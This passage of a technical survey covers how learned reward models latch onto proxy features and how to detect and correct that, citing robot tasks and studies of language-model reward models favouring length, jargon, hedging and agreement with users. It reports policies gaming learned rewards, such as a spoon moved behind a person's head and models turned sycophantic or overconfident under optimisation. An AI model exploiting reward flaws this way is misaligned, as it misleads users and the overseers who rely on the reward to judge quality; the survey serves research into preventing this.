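| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | 43.7% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 0.0% |
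| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | 0.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 1.3% |

Policies trained on the true reward succeeded 83% of the time on Reacher, 99% on Feeding and 97% on Itch Scratching, with returns of −5.6, 128.9 and 248.4. For each task's largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward performed badly, yet it scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward (277 versus 124 on Feeding). It had optimised the learned reward successfully, so the learned reward was at fault.

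More data helped on Feeding but barely on Itch Scratching. The largest dataset's 52,326 comparisons involve only 324 trajectories, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Many of the pairs were probably easy, since a nearly random trajectory differs from a skilled one in dozens of ways, and almost any of them predicts the label.

The outcome was better on HalfCheetah, a task where a simulated animal runs forwards. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the good policy scored about as high under the learned reward as the policy trained on that reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

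### What went wrong in each task

The Feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth predicts the reward about as well as the distance does. The learned reward used the signed difference, so it kept rising as the spoon moved behind the head. The problem was mainly missing contrasts, because few training trajectories went behind the head.

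The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Its reward network received several inputs that the true reward does not use, including joint angles and angular velocities, and speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training data. The policy improved as Tien and colleagues removed more of these inputs. Validation accuracy also rose slightly, which they interpret as a sign that the data contained some evidence against the irrelevant inputs. If so, the failure was partly due to biased training, which did not use that evidence. On Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the true reward also uses the misleading input.

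The Itch Scratching task requires contact with the right spot, movement between contacts and limited force. The network received all the necessary measurements but did not combine them correctly, even with more data and capacity. When the researchers added an input that showed directly whether the robot had scratched, performance rose sharply. They suspect simple correlations with a few variables kept the network from learning a relation that involves many. This explanation is consistent with gradient starvation, although the researchers did not measure the gradients.

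They also varied the labels and the inputs. A simulated person who chose according to the Bradley–Terry model mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Held-out accuracy stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the policies performed much worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

When the network could not observe the food in the Feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A matching run with full information succeeded 97% of the time. A good policy was possible even without observing the food, since one trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time under that restriction. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the outcome also depends heavily on the set-up.

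### Proxies in language-model reward models

When language models learn rewards from human choices, all three faults can occur at once. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the common pattern, in which a reward model is highly accurate on data where verbosity, tone or agreement correlates with quality, and much less accurate on data where it does not.

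RM-Bench measures this drop using easy pairs, where style favours the better answer, and hard pairs, where style favours the worse one. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with the ordinary preference loss. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% on the easy pairs and 41.3% on the hard pairs, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.3% and 49.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model often preferred the worse answer when style favoured it.

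Liu and colleagues argue that this reliance develops during training. They measured how much each pair's margin changed under superficial edits and gave sensitive pairs less influence. The model scored 69.0% overall with the ordinary loss, 66.4% when they took the measurements before training, and 73.1% when they repeated them during training. This is weak evidence about when the reliance develops, because the reward head has learned nothing about preferences before training. The first measurements would therefore be uninformative even if the pretrained features already favoured style.

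Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated five possible proxies: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They rewrote answers to increase one property while keeping the rest of the content roughly the same, then compared reward models' preferences with the majority votes of three people. The models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases on average across the five properties, and in more than 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The correlation between a property and preference averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

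The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time; when only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. People disliked added jargon in the controlled pairs, so its slight advantage in the training data probably came from other qualities of the answers that contained it. In that case, a model that gives jargon a positive weight rewards a feature that was correlated with people's choices but did not cause them.

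List formatting is a weaker case. Reward models ranked the formatted answer first in 89.5% of controlled pairs, but this figure is not comparable to the 65.5%, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny positive weight on formatting always puts the formatted one first. People also liked lists in the controlled pairs, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases.

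Newer reward models still have such problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found them in five of these models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics questions with correct answers of about 170 or about 480 words. An older model favoured the long correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent a preference for length, had the opposite bias and more often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

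Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models also preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they otherwise answered correctly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar weakness in public reward models. For each prompt that contained a misconception, it compared 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

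These tests show that the proxies exist but seldom show why. Annotators may like agreement, which would make their choices misleading, or agreement may accompany good answers in the training pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests an explanation that would fit biased training. The reward comes to depend on the amount of detail in a mathematical solution because detail is easy to detect, while checking correctness takes step-by-step reasoning. This explanation is plausible and resembles the Itch Scratching result.

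### How optimisation exposes hidden errors

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks options like those in its training data. A policy trained against the model searches for options with the highest reward, and these may be very unusual. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned reward keeps rising during this search while true quality falls.

With the usual penalty of strength β on moving away from the starting language model, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

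π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting model gives a bad kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, and a proxy gives such answers a reward of 10, while all others get 0. With β = 1, the optimised policy gives the bad kind about 69% of the time, because e^10 ≈ 22,000 outweighs its rarity. Held-out accuracy would almost certainly miss the error. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 answers, so the expected number of bad ones is 0.2.

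The calculation assumes that optimisation reaches its best possible policy, which real training only approaches. A larger β would also reduce the share of bad answers, to about 1.5% at β = 2, but it would restrain useful changes as well as harmful ones.

The same thing happened with the robots. In 96.6% of comparisons between a folded arm and one that reached its target, the Reacher reward correctly ranked the folded arm lower, but its training data included few arms that spun at high speed. The reward rose slightly with speed. This effect hardly changed how it ranked the held-out pairs, but it dominated the reward once the policy had learned to spin.

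Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, using a distance that ignores differences that don't affect which behaviour is best. A larger network reduced the distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on the kind of states seen in reward training, which they could test in advance, but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the states that the new policy visited.

Correcting one proxy can lead optimisation to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Across four training runs per setting, neither of these problems occurred without the penalty, so ordinary optimisation was not responsible. Accuracy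 on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a test limited to such questions would have missed the damage.

They also prove that no score from a fixed distribution of test answers can reliably show whether a bias has been removed rather than moved to another feature or overcorrected, even if the score uses the true reward. Reward models can agree on the test answers and still differ on the answers that an optimised policy produces. The theorem shows that this can happen, and the length-penalty experiment gives one real case, but neither shows how common it is.

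### Hand-coded and pretrained features

Hand-coded features are also risky, because the weights cannot express a property that the designer left out of the formulas. Tien and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues on agents that exploited rewards written entirely by hand. Hand-coded features are also just as vulnerable to misleading choices and missing contrasts. Their advantage is that a designer knows what each one computes and can notice when an important property is missing.

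Pretrained features can remove much of the proxy's head start. In the two-feature model, suppose pretraining has raised both a₁ and a₂ to 1, while the weights still start at 0.1. With s held at 0.5, the products at time 0.5 are 0.35 for the proxy and 0.26 for the intended feature. Their ratio is 1.3, the same as with frozen features, whereas it was 3.3 at a similar total in the original example. If pretraining has raised only the intended feature to 1, the products at time 1 are 0.02 for the proxy and 0.44 for the intended feature, so the intended feature has the head start instead.

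Some evidence suggests that language-model features do contain intended properties. Fein and colleagues found the direction in reward models' features that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the models ranked most pairs by something other than that direction. Hong and colleagues trained a reward model to read example comparisons along with each new pair. Its score on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew. Its parameters stayed fixed, so the trained model must already have been able to compute much of what the examples required.

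But pretrained models also represent length, tone and agreement, and they may represent these proxies more strongly than the intended features. All the language-model reward models in the tests above started from pretrained features and still relied on proxies. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction for agreement with the user, the models also became less likely to agree when the user was right. The models' representations of agreeing with a user and recognising a correct suggestion overlap too much for a single direction to separate them.

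## Testing and correcting the learned features

Held-out accuracy can fail to reveal that a learned feature is only a proxy for the intended property, so finding proxies takes other tests. If the features already capture the intended property, refitting the reward weights may be enough, and this takes little data or computation. Otherwise, the network has to learn new features that capture it.

### Looking for a proxy

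When a feature has only a few inputs, a designer can plot it against one or two of them at a time, as Katz and colleagues did for driving. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) does this for a robot arm that works near a stove, a laptop and a person. Distance from the stove should not matter when the stove is off, but one learned feature still varied with it. Another feature, for carrying a cup past a laptop, was low almost everywhere when the cup was full, although it should have risen at the greatest distances.

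Plotting a learned feature can reveal errors only along the inputs that somebody thought to vary. The inputs also need a clear meaning, which the entries of a language model's hidden state lack. Training can mix features without changing the loss, so plotting the whole reward as well is safer.

For chatbot answers, designers can write pairs that differ in a single property. The margin should be near zero when only the suspected proxy changes and clearly positive when only the intended property improves. Both tests are needed, because a model that gives every answer the same reward would pass the first. In the earlier two-feature example, such pairs would have given margins of 1.9 for the proxy and 0.35 for the intended feature at time 9, when held-out accuracy was already 95%.

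Fein and colleagues found that the older reward model that favoured long correct answers to mathematics questions did no better than chance when the correct and wrong answers both had ordinary length. Its apparent skill at mathematics was therefore mostly a preference for length.

They also tested hedging with four versions of an answer. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five models they tested tended to prefer the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. Pairs like these are informative only if the edit changes nothing else. A longer solution, for example, may also be clearer or contain a new mistake.

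Training several models from different random starting values can reveal ambiguities nobody anticipated. The comparison should use margins on unfamiliar pairs, because the loss does not fix the additive constant in each model's reward. In the earlier driving example, two rewards gave the recorded pair the same margin but ranked another pair in opposite orders. Such a disagreement means that the recorded answers do not determine how to rank that pair.

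Agreement between runs is less informative, because a proxy that is easier to learn than the intended feature is probably easier to learn in every run. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites earlier work showing that using several reward models together, as an ensemble, reduces exploitation of reward errors but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often share systematic errors.

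The test closest to actual use is to search for the options with the highest reward and have people inspect them. Tien and colleagues discovered the spinning arm this way. A thorough search can take a lot of computation because it means training a policy. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents from five random seeds and ran 125 landings for each reward function in a simulated moon-landing task. The search can also miss errors, and people have to recognise the ones it finds, which is easy for a spinning arm but may be harder for a confident, wrong proof.

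### Refitting only the weights

None of these tests shows whether the features fail to capture the intended property or w gives it too little weight. To find out, a designer can freeze the network, discard w and fit new weights to comparisons in which the proxy no longer predicts the choice. If the refitted model does well on new pairs of this kind, the features captured the intended property and the old weights were wrong. If it does badly, the features probably don't capture the property, at least not in a form that a weighted sum can use.

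The test needs pairs in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree, but it also needs pairs in which they agree. If the proxy is length and the test includes only disagreements, the shorter answer wins every pair. A negative weight on length then ranks every pair correctly, even if the features measure nothing except length. Including an equal number of pairs in which the longer answer wins prevents this, because length alone then predicts only half the choices.

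The method comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which studied classification. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background, water or land, usually matched the bird. When it matched in every training image, accuracy on the worst group of test images, such as waterbirds on land, was 38.4%. Replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey raised this accuracy to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained without backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds but relied on the background when one was present.

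To correct the weights, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on validation data with equal numbers of examples from each group. They did this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values let the regression drop irrelevant features. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Proxy | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
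|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair or not | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| How two sentences relate | words such as "no" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Average accuracy fell because the proxies help with typical examples. On the first three tasks, training the whole network on a balanced subset of the data gave worst-group accuracies of 89.1%, 85.6% and 68.9%, all lower than with refitting. Data with a strong proxy can therefore still be useful for training features, as long as the weights are fitted to balanced data.

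Refitting the weights cannot always correct a network's reliance on misleading cues. In one test, each image showed a digit above a car or a truck, and the digit predicted the label in every training image. Refitting could not reliably recover the difference between cars and trucks, but it could when the digit predicted the label in only 99% of training images. Another test used images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. Refitting raised the share that a network classified by shape instead of texture from 21% to 34%, but training a whole network on images without texture cues raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that refitting could improve worst-group accuracy on medical data but remained susceptible to proxies.

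With reward models, a failed refit may just mean there were too few comparisons, as in the ten-answer refit by Barreto and colleagues. One safeguard is to refit with the same number of pairs for a property that the features almost certainly encode, such as length. If that refit also fails, the test is too weak. Running the original test on the pretrained network too shows whether reward training removed the property being tested or the network never had it in usable form.

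Nobody seems to have published this full test on a preference reward model. Fein and colleagues come close with their method for removing a direction from the features. To find the direction for length, they average the features of long correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. The corrected features are φ − (p·φ)p, and the reward becomes

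w·(φ − (p·φ)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·φ.

The right-hand side contains the original features and a new weight vector, so this correction also changes only the weights. It reduced the models' biases about length, hedging and the order of answers. After the correction for hedging, the models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they ranked wrongly. The features evidently contained some information about the models' uncertainty that the old weights had overridden.

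The method does not need human labels if a language model writes the answers, but a designer has to choose the property. It did not work well for agreement with the user or for a preference for particular language models' writing styles. Removing a direction also cannot add a missing ability, such as telling correct mathematics from incorrect.

### Comparisons that separate the proxy from the intended feature

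If the training data lack contrasts, designers can construct them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two options they prefer and which features mattered. Their algorithm treats any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates a new comparison by swapping the values of those features between the two options and keeping the original answer as the label.

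Suppose one mushroom has a poison level of 0 and a heaviness of 1, and another has a poison level of 10 and a heaviness of 2. Someone prefers the first and mentions only poison. The algorithm adds a pair in which a mushroom with values (0, 2) beats one with values (10, 1). The feature differences of the two pairs are (−10, −1) and (−10, 1). If the reward weight on heaviness is zero, both pairs have the same error factor and their gradients for that weight cancel. Otherwise, the pair with the smaller margin has the larger error factor and pushes the reward weight back towards zero.

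One answer can produce many such pairs. If five irrelevant features all differ, swapping every combination gives 31 new comparisons. People may leave out something they care about, which would make some of the new labels wrong. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only values that appear in the original pair. They also acknowledge that swapping a property such as toxicity between two texts is hard.

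Designers can also use the current learned features to choose new questions, as Katz and colleagues suggested but did not test. The two driving rewards above show why this could help. Asking about the recorded pair again would not distinguish between them, since both give it the same margin. But they give the other pair margins of 3.3 and −0.45, so asking about that pair would help tell them apart. If the driver made the choice the first reward predicts, the answer would favour that reward by about 2.5 to 1. The opposite choice would favour the second reward by about 17 to 1. However, this method finds no disagreement to ask about if every candidate reward relies on the same proxy.

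### Asking about one feature at a time

Besides choosing the better option overall, people can compare the options on each feature separately. Peng and colleagues train on the total loss

(1 − β) × preference loss + β × feature loss,

with β = 0.5 in their experiments. The feature loss applies the same cross-entropy formula to each feature's own contribution to the reward. This also removes most of the freedom to mix features, because a mixed feature would predict the answers about individual features badly.

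In simulations with six mushroom features, combining feature questions with swapped pairs produced accurate rewards from the fewest examples. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Leaving out either part made the results slightly worse. The full method also beat ordinary comparisons on a flight-booking task with real written descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. All the reward models were linear, so the experiments don't show how feature questions would affect a deep network.

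Peng and colleagues measured the human effort by having 36 people each answer 30 questions of one type. Those who compared every feature took longer and reported more frustration than those who made ordinary comparisons. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase in either, which is surprising if they had to answer the same feature questions and write a description as well. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The participants also worked from reward functions that the researchers gave them, so the study tested whether people can answer such questions but not whether the answers capture their own tastes.

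### Training features separately or jointly

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues train each feature before the reward. They start with a hand-coded or previously learned feature, such as distance from the stove, and train a network to adjust it to the circumstances. A person compares two situations at a time and picks the one in which the robot better respects that feature, or calls them equal. If the stove is off in both, the person should call them equal wherever the robot's arm is. The researchers then freeze these calibrated features and fit only the reward weights to ordinary comparisons.

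They compared this with a network that learned shared features jointly with reward weights for 1, 10, 25 or 50 tasks, much like the earlier models with weights for many people. Both approaches learned features from the same number of simulated answers, 100 if circumstances affected one feature and 300 if they affected all three. Each approach then learned ten new rewards. Calibrated features gave up to 15% higher accuracy after five to ten comparisons per reward, and could match the joint models' accuracy with a tenth as many comparisons. The advantage was smaller when all three features needed calibration.

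The comparison gave separate training advantages unrelated to the order of training. The calibrated method started with named features, and when only one needed adjustment, that feature was already identified and the other two were exactly right. The joint network also had to divide its 100 answers among the tasks, which left only two per task when there were 50. The result therefore supports asking people about features directly, but it does not show that separate training would perform better if both methods received the same information.

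The same experiments tested whether to freeze the features or keep training them on each new reward. Freezing worked best for calibrated features. For jointly learned features, freezing made little difference with five to ten comparisons, but with more data, further training worked better. This suggests that freezing is a good choice when the features are already right and a poor one when comparisons could still improve them.

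Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. They answered 50 practice questions and 100 questions about each of two features. They rated every calibrated feature above the original one without knowing which model was which. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 questions and then levelled off. Participants judged the features on a screen, so the study did not test how a robot behaves when it uses them. Six participants wanted roughly the same relationship for distance between a sharp utensil and a person, while the other six described five different ones, so calibrating that feature once for everybody would have suited only half of them.

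### Learning features from what people try out

People also reveal what interests them while they explore. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for a small robot that finds lost items. The participants browsed large collections of videos, sounds and head movements, and each tried about 73 of them on the robot, at 9 seconds per try. Answering a direct question by choosing a favourite among three options took 27 seconds.

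The algorithm takes two behaviours that a person tried and one that they ignored, or two that they ignored and one that they tried. It trains the network to place the two from the same group closer together than either is to the odd one out. For behaviours A and P from the same group and N from the other, the loss is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between features and α is the required gap. The training uses no preference comparisons, and nobody has to name a feature.

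Dennler and colleagues then fitted rewards to the rankings of 42 new people. They measured how closely the estimated weights matched the direction of each person's favourite signal, averaged over 100 comparisons, where 1 is a perfect score. Features that used exploratory actions scored highest in 13 of 15 settings (three kinds of signal, each with five different numbers of features). For sounds with eight features, the best version that used exploratory actions scored 0.438, and the best alternative scored 0.267.

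These numbers somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because it had three versions. In 12 of the 13 wins, the best version also trained the network to reconstruct the behaviours. The version that used exploratory actions alone won only once. The study compared the method with random, pretrained and self-supervised features, so it does not show whether exploration beats joint training on comparisons. The method may also introduce its own proxy, because people chose what to try from a still frame, a graph or a picture of the sound. An attractive preview could lead to many tries even if the behaviour itself was not good.

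### Replacing the cross-entropy loss

Changing the loss requires no extra answers. Muslimani and colleagues propose Soft-TAC, a smooth measure of how many comparisons the model ranks correctly. The loss is the average of

1 − tanh(αm),

where m is the margin and α sets how sharply the loss changes around zero. With α = ½, the loss for a pair is exactly 2s, twice the error factor, and the size of its slope is 2s(1 − s). The slope of the cross-entropy loss has size s. The table compares them.

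| Margin | Cross-entropy slope | Soft-TAC slope |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.013 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.210 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Under Soft-TAC, a pair that the model confidently ranks opposite to its label has almost no influence, which is useful if the label is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, labeling mistakes don't change the best reward function as long as fewer than half the labels for any given pair are wrong.

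Soft-TAC made modest gains over cross-entropy on standard tasks. With 148 comparisons from one person, agents trained on the Soft-TAC reward landed on the moon-lander's target pad 70% of the time, against 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). In Reacher, the average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with cross-entropy (p = 0.055), while agents trained on the true reward averaged −3.5. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forwards, the returns were nearly equal.

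Soft-TAC's clearest gain over cross-entropy came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Muslimani and colleagues labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and trained a single weight, on progress along the track. Cross-entropy set the weight to 0.5, and the resulting agents averaged 277.7 seconds per lap and failed to complete 11.0 laps. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0, and its agents averaged 270.7 seconds and failed to complete 1.2 laps. The progress feature misranked some pairs, and under cross-entropy the large gradients from those pairs kept the weight low. This is good evidence that Soft-TAC can help when a feature is right but imperfect, which is a different problem from relying on a proxy.

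Soft-TAC can make a model rely more on a proxy than cross-entropy training does. In the earlier two-feature example, cross-entropy training ended with products of 2.94 for the proxy and 1.39 for the intended feature. With Soft-TAC and α = ½, the intended product settles at ½ log 5 ≈ 0.80, while the proxy product grows without limit. The pairs in which the proxy fails have less influence on training as the model relies more on the proxy. In the large-α limit, the loss is also the same for every reward that ranks all the training pairs correctly, whether the reward uses the intended feature or a proxy.

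### Subtracting a known proxy

A correction can also target one proxy, and length has received the most attention because it is easy to measure. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount per character. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), this is unreliable and cannot help with reward models that already score short answers higher. The paper instead estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate, which reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to about zero. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone and uses its predictions to correct the reward model. Training alternates between the two networks.

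If better answers really do tend to be longer, a correct reward will correlate with length, and forcing that correlation to zero will distort the reward. Suppose accuracy and length each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the reward equals accuracy. The reward then rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of length. Subtracting this trend gives accuracy − 0.5 × length, which penalises the longer of two equally accurate answers.

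This seems to happen in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which Bu and colleagues tested two corrections. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other used separate outputs for quality and length. Both reduced the correlation with length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A better check is to hold quality fixed and vary length, then hold length fixed and vary quality.

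Correcting several proxies at once is harder. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts the neurons associated with five kinds of bias. The number of neurons adjusted for each bias can take seven values, which gives 16,807 combinations, and the search tries 100 of them. Someone also has to choose which biases to correct, and optimisation may exploit one that was left out.

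### When nobody can name the proxy

Most of these corrections require a person to name either the proxy or the intended feature. Refitting requires balanced groups, constructing pairs requires a chosen property to vary, and calibrating features requires a list of what matters. Learning features from exploratory actions doesn't require a person to name either one, but nobody has tested whether the resulting features avoid proxies. Training from several seeds can expose an ambiguity that nobody has named, but it misses errors that all the runs share.

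Another approach, Just Train Twice, trains one classifier, then gives the examples it got wrong more influence when training a second. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, its worst-group accuracies on the four tasks were 86.7%, 81.1%, 72.6% and 69.3%, well above those of ordinary training and somewhat below those of refitting. The method does not require identifying the proxy in the training data, but its developers tuned it on validation data with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field depend on such labels at some stage.

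Applied to preference comparisons, Just Train Twice would increase the influence of a pair that the model confidently ranks against its label, because the pair may be a counterexample to a proxy. Soft-TAC would reduce that influence, because the label may be a mistake. The margin is the same in both cases, so a loss that depends only on the margin treats them the same way. Asking people to compare those pairs again could show which labels are mistakes. If the proxy fails in 5% of 1,000 comparisons, that means about 50 extra questions, and nobody has to know in advance what the proxy is.
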